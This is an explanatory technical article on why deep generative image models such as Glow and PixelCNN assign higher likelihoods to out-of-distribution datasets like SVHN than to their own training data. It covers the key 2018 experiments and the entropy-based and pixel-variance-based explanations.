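# Why deep generative models assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data

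## Why was a model's likelihood expected to reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the probability distribution of some kind of data, such as photographs or text. Many of these models can also assign any input a likelihood, a number that measures how probable the input is under the learned distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input comes from a different source than the model's training data. Likelihood seems like an obvious tool for this task because an input unlike the training data should get a low one. In 2018, however, several groups found that such an input can get a higher likelihood than the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods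 to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

To see why this surprised people, it helps to know what they wanted the likelihood for and what the number is.

### Confident answers to foreign inputs

Classifiers created the practical need for a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these numbers, when read as the classifier's confidence, can be high even for inputs unlike the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the chosen digit was 91%. For images of typeface characters, the average was 92%. They attributed much of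 this to the softmax, which exponentiates the scores, so that a small gap between scores becomes a large gap in probability.

Classifiers can also give high confidence to unfamiliar inputs for a geometric reason. Many networks use ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear on each. An input moved outward in a fixed direction eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top score and the rest generally keeps growing. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks almost always give high confidence far from the training data. Pixel values are bounded, so images can't lie arbitrarily far out, and the argument probably explains only part of what Hendrycks and Gimpel measured.

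However, Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that confidence tends to be somewhat lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when it is high in absolute terms, and that this difference was often enough to tell the two apart. It was less reliable in their harder cases. For example, a network that labelled parts of speech in newswire text had an average confidence of 93% on weblog text, and its confidence separated the two sources only slightly better than chance.

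A digit classifier is trained to distinguish ten digits, but not to recognize whether a picture shows a digit at all. It models $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an input $x$. The proposed filter would model $p(x)$, the distribution of the inputs, and let the classifier answer only when $p(x)$ is high enough.

### Density, likelihood and bits per dimension

For continuous data, $p(x)$ is a density, not a probability. Density is probability per unit of volume at a point, and adding it up over a region gives the probability of that region. Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than 1. For example, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 throughout that interval, and the probability that it falls between 0.1 and 0.2 is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Researchers call the density that a trained model assigns to an input the input's likelihood,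 and they usually work with its logarithm.

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until the average log-likelihood of the training examples is as high as possible. The justification runs through the KL divergence, which measures the average extra cost of describing data from the true distribution $p^*$ with the model $p_\theta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}[\log p^*(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

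The first term is minus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on $\theta$, so the only way to reduce the divergence is to raise the second expectation. The divergence reaches zero only when the model matches the true distribution. Density must also integrate to one over the input space, so if training increases it around the training images, it must decrease somewhere else. Much of the intuition behind the filter relies on this decrease, but the objective does not specify where it happens.

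Digital images store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a continuous model can reach arbitrarily high density on them by placing narrow spikes at those numbers. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the usual remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. The continuous model then defines a discrete model, in which the probability of an image is the total probability in the unit cube that its noisy copies fill. The average log-density of the noisy data never exceeds the average log-probability of the original images under this discrete model. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, that average log-probability is the average number of bits per image that an ideal lossless code built on the discrete model would use.

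Dividing by the number $D$ of values in the image gives bits per dimension, the usual unit in this literature:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels and a model gives their actual values the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, or $2^{-8}$, which corresponds to 8 bits for the image, or 2 bits per dimension. A model that gives all 256 shades an equal chance would score 8 bits per dimension. A lower score means a higher likelihood. Dividing by the number of dimensions makes enormous differences in likelihood look small. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if it scores one bit per dimension lower than another image of the same size, its likelihood is $2^{3072}$ times higher.

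### How the models compute a likelihood

The four-pixel example is a miniature **autoregressive model**. PixelCNN, the standard one for images, goes through the picture row by row and predicts each value from all the values before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is a distribution over the 256 possible values, and the product is an exact probability. Language models do the same with words or pieces of words.

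A **normalizing flow** gets its likelihood from geometry. The network is an invertible function $f$ that maps an image $x$ to a point $z = f(x)$ of the same dimension, and training shapes $f$ so that real images land where simple Gaussian noise would. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_x(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

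The first term is the density of the noise at the point to which $f$ maps the image. The second, the volume term, corrects for stretching, using the determinant to measure how much a tiny volume around $x$ grows under $f$. In one dimension, let $f(x) = 2x$ with standard Gaussian noise. A short interval around $x$ maps to an interval twice as long in noise space, which holds about twice the probability of one of the original length. The density at $x = 0$ is therefore twice the noise density of 0.399, or about 0.80.

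Computing the determinant for a large network would normally take a lot of computation. Flows avoid this with coupling layers, which split the input into two halves, leave one half unchanged, and use it to compute a scale and a shift for each value in the other half. The layer is easy to invert, and its log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. Glow, which Diederik Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal introduced in 2018, stacks many such layers and mixes the channels between them with learned matrices. Flows were attractive for detecting unfamiliar inputs because they give exact densities, which is partly why Nalisnick and colleagues chose Glow as their main subject.

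A **variational autoencoder** (VAE) explains an image through hidden variables $z$, which a decoder network turns into a distribution over images. The likelihood of $x$ is the average of $p(x \mid z)$ over every possible $z$, an integral that nobody can compute exactly for a realistic network. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the hidden variables that could have produced $x$, and this gives a lower bound:

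$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution over the hidden variables moves away from their prior distribution. The bound can be low because the image is improbable under the model or because the bound is loose.

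Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do not provide a comparable likelihood. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random noise into images, against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator is generally not invertible, so there is no formula for the density it assigns to a given photograph. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) classes GANs as implicit models for this reason, and Nalisnick and colleagues left them out of their experiments because evaluating a GAN's likelihood was still an open problem.

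### The standard test

A detector needs a test with inputs that are foreign beyond dispute. Hendrycks and Gimpel took them from other public datasets. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the name "out-of-distribution detection" and with this recycling of datasets, at a time when work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data. The recipe is to train on one dataset, score its held-out test images as the familiar cases, and score images from a second dataset as the foreign ones. Five datasets recur throughout the literature:

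- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- FashionMNIST: greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, made as a harder drop-in replacement for MNIST with the same size and numbers.
- CIFAR-10: 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): colour photographs of digits from house fronts, also 32 by 32 pixels.
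- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of foreign inputs that a detector catches against the share of familiar ones it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random foreign input gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. If three familiar images score 2, 3 and 5 and two foreign ones score 4 and 6, the foreign image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give familiar inputs higher anomaly scores than foreign ones. For a likelihood detector, the anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood.

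Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, but anyone who deploys the detector has to choose one. Hendrycks and Gimpel also point out that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. Anomalies are usually much rarer than normal inputs, so even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

### Rejecting inputs of low density

The idea of using likelihood to filter out unfamiliar inputs is much older than deep generative models. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wrote that it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. He named novel inputs as an important source of error and tried a quantitative measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with first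 proposing generative models for this purpose, with a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, had similarly recommended building a density model of the inputs alongside a classifier for fault monitoring, so that faults absent from the training data would not be mistaken for known ones.

In modern notation, the rule accepts an input when $p(x) > \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. One can set $\lambda$ so that the accepted region holds, say, 95% of the probability, which means rejecting one familiar input in twenty. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that where density is low, the classifier probably had too few training examples to make a reliable decision. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, a 2020 critique, attributes part of the rule's appeal to vocabulary. People expect an anomaly to be unlikely,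 and because statisticians call a density a "likelihood", "unlikely" is easily taken to mean "of low density". Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still call likelihood the most natural score for a generative model, and they defend the rule formally by proving that the threshold gives the best possible AUROC if foreign inputs are spread evenly over the input space.

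By 2017 deep generative models could fit densities to whole images, and Bishop's rule seemed ready for much wider use. Nalisnick and colleagues trace a revival of the rule to a December 2017 panel discussion at Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference, a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The speakers included Max Welling, a co-inventor of the VAE, so people who built these models were discussing the proposal.

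*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, has a section on machine-learning systems whose inputs change after training. For example, a cleaning robot that learned to use harsh materials on factory floors could do damage with them in an office. The agenda's goals are for such a system to often perform well on the new distribution and to detect when it is performing badly. It discusses density estimates mainly as a way to re-weight training data. Given good models of the old input distribution $p_0$ and the new one $p^*$, one can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ to estimate performance under the new conditions. This works only if the two distributions are close and the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, and nobody can check the second condition without labels. The agenda also considers generative models, whose assumptions are more testable,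 but warns that they are "even more fragile" than classifiers when the model family does not fit the data. That caution seems justified in hindsight. The agenda does not propose simply filtering out low-density inputs.

The best experimental support came from adversarial examples, images that an attacker alters almost invisibly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) conjectured that such images lie in regions of low probability, and compared this to training a model on MNIST and testing it on SVHN. They trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then scored images they had altered with four attacks and with random noise, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered images had systematically lower log-likelihoods, although the PixelCNN's training had used neither the attacks nor the targeted classifier.

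Song and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. They ranked a new image's likelihood among those of the $N$ training images. If $T$ training images had likelihoods no higher than the new image's, the p-value was $(T+1)/(N+1)$. With 50,000 training images and $T = 499$, for example, the p-value is about 0.01. The test worked especially well on the noise and on two attacks that make larger changes, and it also found a clear deviation for the two subtler attacks.

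They also built a defence on it, which replaces each image with a similar but more probable one before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tested from 32% to 70%, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a stronger attack that reduced accuracy to 9%.

The later attack does not overturn the original observation that small perturbations lower the likelihood. But the experiment favoured the filter, because every foreign image was a CIFAR-10 image with something like noise added, and noise makes each pixel harder to predict from the ones before it, whatever the picture shows. The result may not carry over to clean images of a different subject, and the experiment did not test the comparison with SVHN.

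Theis and colleagues had meanwhile given a general reason for caution. It was common to judge a generative model by looking at its samples, and they showed that samples and likelihood can come apart in both directions. A model that stores the training images and adds imperceptible noise to them produces excellent samples and has a very poor likelihood on new images. For the opposite case, take a good density model $p$ and a useless one $q$ that generates white noise, and mix them so that 99% of samples come from $q$. The likelihood of any image under the mixture satisfies

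$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100$$

so the mixture loses at most log 100, about 4.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm). For a CIFAR-10 image that is roughly 0.002 bits per dimension, while the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands of nats. A model can thus come out near the top on average likelihood and generate rubbish 99 times in 100.

Theis and colleagues concluded that researchers must evaluate a generative model directly on the task it is meant for. They did not consider unfamiliar inputs, but their advice applies there too, because neither realistic samples nor a good average score on familiar test images establishes what density a model gives to unfamiliar images. As far as Nalisnick and colleagues knew, nobody had tested this in deep generative models before 2018.

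## What did the experiments of 2018 find?

Between September and December 2018, four groups tested the likelihood filter on clean images from datasets the models had not been trained on, and each found cases where it did worse than guessing. Two were building detectors, one was building a benchmark, and one was testing the generative models themselves.

### A low score in a benchmark

The first of these experiments came with a benchmark called OD-test, introduced in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018). The paper objected to the standard two-dataset test because a detector tuned on one kind of out-of-distribution image may learn to recognise only that kind. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little trained a classifier to separate two datasets, which it did almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when they replaced the out-of-distribution dataset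 with a third one. OD-test therefore uses three datasets. A detector learns from the first, sets its threshold using the second, and must then tell the first from the third. Half of the test images come from the first dataset, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Shafaei and colleagues tested each method in 308 such experiments, using MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, several other image collections and random noise. One method was a threshold on the log-likelihood from PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN. Its average accuracy was surprisingly low, and in some settings it was below 50%. With equal numbers of familiar and foreign images, this means the filter rejected familiar images more often than foreign ones. A much cruder method did better on every training dataset. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and set a threshold on the rebuilding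 error.

Poor training doesn't seem to be the reason. The PixelCNN++ that Shafaei and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 2.98 bits per dimension, close to the 2.92 that the original PixelCNN++ paper had reported as the best result at the time. However, the benchmark averaged results over many combinations of datasets, so it doesn't show which images cause the problem, and it didn't include SVHN.

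### House numbers and photographs

In October, Nalisnick and colleagues tested individual pairs of datasets. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and used it to score SVHN's test images, and trained another on FashionMNIST and used it to score MNIST's. Their Glow was smaller than the original so that it would fit on one graphics processor, but it was nearly as good on CIFAR-10, with 3.46 bits per dimension against the original's 3.35. The table gives the average scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more probable.

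| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign test images (SVHN; MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| An image of one constant shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The CIFAR-10 model scored house numbers an average of 1.075 bits per dimension lower than CIFAR-10 test photographs. An image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. An ideal lossless code built on this model would use roughly 10,640 bits for an average CIFAR-10 photograph and 7,340 for an average house number, although the training data contained no house numbers. As a ratio of likelihoods, the gap is about $2^{3300}$, a number with almost a thousand digits. For the FashionMNIST model, the gap of 1.125 bits per dimension is only 882 bits per image,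 because those images have 784 values.

Overfitting can't explain why the CIFAR-10 model assigned higher likelihood to SVHN. The model scored its training images only 0.078 bits per dimension better than unseen CIFAR-10 images, but it scored SVHN images 1.075 better than those same unseen images. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow on SVHN's house numbers, and it gave SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension, only 0.33 better than the model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

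In the histograms that Nalisnick and colleagues plotted, the whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted toward higher likelihoods relative to the CIFAR-10 distribution, so the large gap between the averages doesn't come from a few extreme images. The two distributions overlap somewhat, and AUROC measures by how much.

Choi and Jang found the same reversal independently, using their own Glow model, and posted a first version of their work on 2 October 2018. In the 2019 revision of the paper, *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018), the likelihood of a single Glow trained on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 0.075 on SVHN. This means that a random CIFAR-10 photograph gets a lower likelihood than a random SVHN house number, and so looks more anomalous, in 92.5% of cases.

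In December, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, reported 0.158 for the same pair of datasets with a PixelCNN++. To catch 95% of the house numbers, their filter would also have to reject 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Researchers already knew that an attacker with access to a generative model could construct inputs with extremely high likelihoods. But SVHN is an ordinary public dataset, and nobody had altered its images to fool these models.

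### How far the failure extends

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with other training data. A Glow model trained on CelebA's faces gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to faces. Another, trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) than to ImageNet's test images. The difference was very large for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR datasets. The CIFAR results are also less striking because ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of objects.

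Nalisnick and colleagues also saw the failure in models other than Glow, including RealNVP, an earlier normalizing flow, a PixelCNN and a VAE. It occurred both when the models were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN and when they were trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. The VAE result alone would be weak evidence, because a VAE gives only a lower bound on the likelihood, and the bound could be looser for images like those it was trained on. But the PixelCNN computes exact probabilities, not densities, so neither a loose bound nor the use of a continuous model for discrete data can explain its result.

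The failure depends on which of the two datasets the model is trained on. A Glow trained on SVHN assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and a Glow trained on MNIST assigned lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST, as out-of-distribution detection requires. Choi and colleagues measured a similar asymmetry in VAEs. A VAE trained on MNIST detected FashionMNIST with an AUROC of 1.00, but one trained on FashionMNIST detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.423, so testing only the first pairing would have hidden the failure.

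In early experiments, Choi and colleagues also found that a VAE trained on FashionMNIST reconstructed clothes properly but made MNIST digits barely recognisable. The difference was easy to see, but the pixel-by-pixel error was about the same for both datasets, and this error made up most of the likelihood estimate.

Both groups that reported AUROC also tested their CIFAR-10 models on several other out-of-distribution datasets. Choi and colleagues used Glow, and Hendrycks and colleagues used PixelCNN++. A dash marks a combination that neither group reported.

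| Foreign images | AUROC, Glow | AUROC, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.075 | 0.158 |
| CelebA | 0.756 | – |
| ImageNet, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels | 0.938 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 0.524 |
| Textures | – | 0.694 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | – | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-10 images turned upside down | 0.506 | – |
| Noise with only two possible values | – | 0.442 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

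Reversing the rule, so that it rejects images whose likelihood is too high, would not solve the problem. It would raise Glow's AUROC on SVHN to 0.925 but lower it to 0.062 on ImageNet and to zero on Gaussian noise. The original rule ranks SVHN the wrong way round, but it works very well on some out-of-distribution images and moderately on others. A user who doesn't know which images will arrive can't tell in advance which case applies.

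Glow failed differently on the upside-down photographs. It gave them almost the same likelihoods as upright ones, so likelihood was almost useless for telling whether a horse or a truck was upside down. It is debatable whether a detector should flag such images, but a person would notice the change immediately.

The results also fit the earlier PixelDefend work, in which Song and colleagues detected small perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. Both models in the table easily detected Gaussian noise, but the PixelCNN++ did slightly worse than guessing on two-valued noise.

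### Looking for a fault in the model

Nalisnick and colleagues next investigated whether a particular part of Glow was responsible. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, they separately plotted the two parts of the log-likelihood, the latent term (the log-density of the noise) and the volume term. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope. But the volume term was higher for SVHN by more than enough to offset this difference, so SVHN received the higher total log-likelihood.

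The volume term was also suspect for an independent reason. Maximum-likelihood training rewards a flow for making the term large, which makes the flow's output sensitive to small changes in the image. Researchers usually penalise this sensitivity in neural networks because such changes are often just noise.

To test the suspicion, Nalisnick and colleagues built a Glow whose volume term can't differ between images. They removed the scaling from the coupling layers and kept the shift, which moves points without stretching the space around them. Only the learned matrices that mix the colour channels still change the volume, and they are the same for every image. If $U_k$ is the matrix in step $k$, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image, the volume term is

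$$\log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right| = HW \sum_k \log |\det U_k|$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the image $x$, so the volume term adds the same constant to every score, and only the latent term can affect the ranking. This constant-volume Glow still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the CIFAR-10 training images. The reversal can therefore occur without a variable volume term, even though that term accounts for it in the standard model.

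Flows can assign SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than their training images in different ways. A constant-volume flow must map the house numbers closer to the centre of the Gaussian noise on average, because nothing else can raise their likelihood. In the standard Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues, the house numbers had a lower latent term, which means they landed slightly farther from the centre than the training images, but the volume term was large enough to give them a higher likelihood overall. Choi and colleagues wrote that SVHN's high likelihood implies that the flow maps house numbers closer to the centre, which is true of constant-volume flows but not of this Glow.

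In a smaller check, Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether the failure depended on how Glow computes its scales. Their model had used an exponential, which has no upper bound. Kingma and Dhariwal's public code for Glow uses a sigmoid, which keeps each scale below one, so the coupling layers can only shrink volume. Nalisnick and colleagues report that the failure also occurs with the sigmoid.

Training time made no difference either. SVHN's average score stayed above CIFAR-10's throughout the standard Glow's training, so stopping early would not have corrected the ranking.

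They also trained five Glows from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{m=1}^{5} p(x; \theta_m)$$

Averaging several models had made classifiers less overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but averaging the likelihoods of five generative models gave nearly the same result as using one. The average of five positive numbers is never more than the largest of them and never less than a fifth of it, so the ensemble's log-likelihood for an image is always within $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, of the highest of the five. That difference is negligible beside a gap of 3,300 bits. The experiment reveals little about whether the five models agree with one another. Choi and colleagues based their own detector on disagreement between models.

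The last check used artificial images. A uniform grey square (every value 128) scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, or about 1,800 bits for the whole image, roughly a sixth of what an average CIFAR-10 photograph needs. An entirely black image scored 0.339 under the FashionMNIST model. Nalisnick and colleagues note that earlier work had already found that generative models often give constant inputs the highest likelihood. Random pixels scored 15.773 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, nearly twice the 8 bits of uniform guessing. Glow had clearly learned something about photographs, since it assigned random pixels such a low likelihood. But a filter based on its likelihoods would accept a uniform grey square more readily than a typical photograph from its own training set.

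### The authors' explanations

Shafaei and colleagues offered the first explanation, suspecting the autoregressive design of PixelCNN++. They thought the network learns to estimate likelihood only near the training data, so its estimates for distant images are unreliable. Later results count against blaming the autoregressive design, because flows and VAEs fail on the same pairs of datasets. Estimates far from the training data could still be unreliable, but this explanation is incomplete. Unreliable estimates might be expected to err in both directions, whereas the models consistently assigned SVHN too high a likelihood across different designs and random starting points.

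Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that likelihoods alone can't identify the training data or inputs like it, and they urged caution about using these models in unprotected, public-facing systems. They suggested that the models capture low-level image statistics more than what the images depict. In a mathematical analysis, they traced SVHN's higher likelihood to its pixel values, which have about the same average as those of CIFAR-10 but vary less. They did not claim to have found a defect in deep generative models. They thought better architectures or training methods might solve the problem, but that it might also be "a fundamental limitation of high-dimensional likelihoods".

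Hendrycks and colleagues called the SVHN result unexpected and proposed training the model on examples of outliers to fix it. Choi and colleagues focused more on the cause, arguing that even an exact likelihood may be the wrong score, because in many dimensions the point of highest density can be very unlike a typical sample. But they thought it premature to treat this as the only explanation, since their ensemble detector correctly identified SVHN as out-of-distribution when, by the same argument, it should have failed.

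The groups disagreed about what a better model would achieve. Shafaei and colleagues had assumed that a perfect density estimator could solve outlier detection, which would mean that the models of 2018 were not good enough. Choi and colleagues' view of exact likelihoods implied that even a perfect model could fail. None of the four groups had an experiment that could show which view was right, because nobody knows the true density of photographs.

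## Do simpler images score higher whatever the model was trained on?

The average log-likelihood that a model assigns to a dataset splits exactly into two parts, and one of them doesn't depend on the model at all. This follows from the same KL formula that justifies maximum-likelihood training. Let $p$ be the trained model and $q$ the distribution of some foreign images. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] &= \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] \\ &= -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\end{aligned}$$

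$H(q)$ is the entropy of the foreign images, the average number of bits that the best possible code for them would use. It is low for simple, predictable images. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed when the code is based on $p$ instead. A model can therefore assign a high average likelihood to a foreign dataset that it fits badly, if the dataset's entropy is low enough.

Even a perfect model can assign higher likelihood to foreign data than to its training data. Suppose the training data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned that distribution exactly. The KL divergence is then zero for the training data, so their average negative log-likelihood equals their entropy, 1.419 nats. Foreign data from a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation have an entropy of 0.726 nats and a KL divergence to the model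 of 0.318 nats. These add up to an average negative log-likelihood of 1.044 nats, which is lower than the training data's and therefore means a higher likelihood.

### The entropy of house numbers

The Glow models that Nalisnick and colleagues trained give a rough idea of how large the entropy and the KL divergence are for real images. SVHN's house numbers average 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under the model trained on SVHN. By the identity, the second figure is SVHN's entropy plus a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the entropy is at most 2.057. The KL divergence from SVHN to the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions.

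So the CIFAR-10 model does fit house numbers badly, and the bad fit adds at least 1,020 bits per image. But house numbers need far fewer bits than photographs when each is scored by the model trained on it. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.464 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, which is about 4,320 bits per image more than a house number takes under the SVHN model. Subtracting the 1,020 bits leaves 3,300 bits per image, which is how much higher the CIFAR-10 model's log-likelihood is for house numbers than for photographs.

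The same calculation applies to the greyscale pair. MNIST images take 1.833 bits per dimension under the FashionMNIST model and 1.262 under a model trained on MNIST, so using the FashionMNIST model adds at least 448 bits per image. That is less than the 1,330 extra bits that FashionMNIST images take compared with MNIST images when each dataset has its own model, so it does not offset the difference.

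The identity also explains the asymmetry in the 2018 results. When a model trained on house numbers scores photographs, the photographs' higher entropy and their KL divergence from the model both lower the likelihood, so the photographs correctly score below the house numbers.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, proposed this decomposition as an explanation of the reversal. The formula itself was standard, but as far as they knew, nobody had considered what the entropy term does to out-of-distribution detection. They also moved from averages to individual images. Pick a random foreign image and a random familiar one, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the foreign log-likelihood minus the familiar one. If $\mu$ is positive, Chebyshev's inequality gives

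$$P(\text{the foreign image scores higher}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

If the average gap is four times its standard deviation, for example, the foreign image scores higher in at least 93.75% of pairs. So a large enough difference in entropy can make the filter fail on nearly every image, provided the scores within each dataset don't vary too much.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, partly because entropy is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. The 4,320 bits above include whatever each Glow fails to capture about its own training data, so they are not an exact measure of an entropy difference.

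A more serious limit is that the identity holds for every model, so it can't explain why the KL divergence is as small as it is. If the model gave house numbers no density, the KL divergence would be infinite and no entropy difference could offset it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the problem, because a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers zero density if the two kinds of image never overlap, and real models don't do this.

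### Pixel variance

In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues had tried to predict the reversal from simple statistics of the two datasets. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around a point $x_0$, took the average over the foreign distribution $q$ and over the training distribution $p^*$, and subtracted:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx{} & \nabla \log p(x_0)^\top \left(\mathbb{E}_q[x] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x]\right) \\ & + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}\end{aligned}$$

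Here $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. The first term depends on the difference between their average images. Nalisnick and colleagues assumed that both averages equal $x_0$, which removes the term. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the averages differ by less than 38 on the 256-step scale at every pixel, so the assumption is rough but defensible. The remaining term is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the average image, multiplied by the difference in variance.

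For the constant-volume Glow, the curvature takes a simple form, and the predicted advantage of SVHN over CIFAR-10 is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left[\alpha_1^2(61.9 - 49.6) + \alpha_2^2(59.2 - 52.7) + \alpha_3^2(68.1 - 53.6)\right]$$

In each bracket, the first number is CIFAR-10's variance in one colour channel and the second is SVHN's. Both are summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The constant $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the model's Gaussian noise, and the $\alpha$s depend on the matrices that mix the colour channels. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three channels, and the $\alpha$s are squared, so the expression is positive for practically any parameters the model could learn.

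This is the one-dimensional Gaussian example in more dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The formula also agrees with their findings that averaging five models changed nothing and that the gap stayed about the same throughout training. It also fits the model trained on ImageNet, which assigned the highest likelihoods to SVHN. Of these datasets, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN has the smallest.

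Greying an image moves every pixel value closer to 128, which shrinks the variance. When this was used to test whether lower variance raises likelihood, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. However, greying also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes each pixel easier to predict from the others, so the test doesn't show whether lower variance or greater predictability raised the likelihood.

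Nalisnick and colleagues called the expansion "a crude approximation". It is accurate only near the average image, which is a grey blur unlike any actual photograph. The final formula covers constant-volume flows, not the standard Glow, and its derivation ignores correlations between pixels, which are very strong in natural images.

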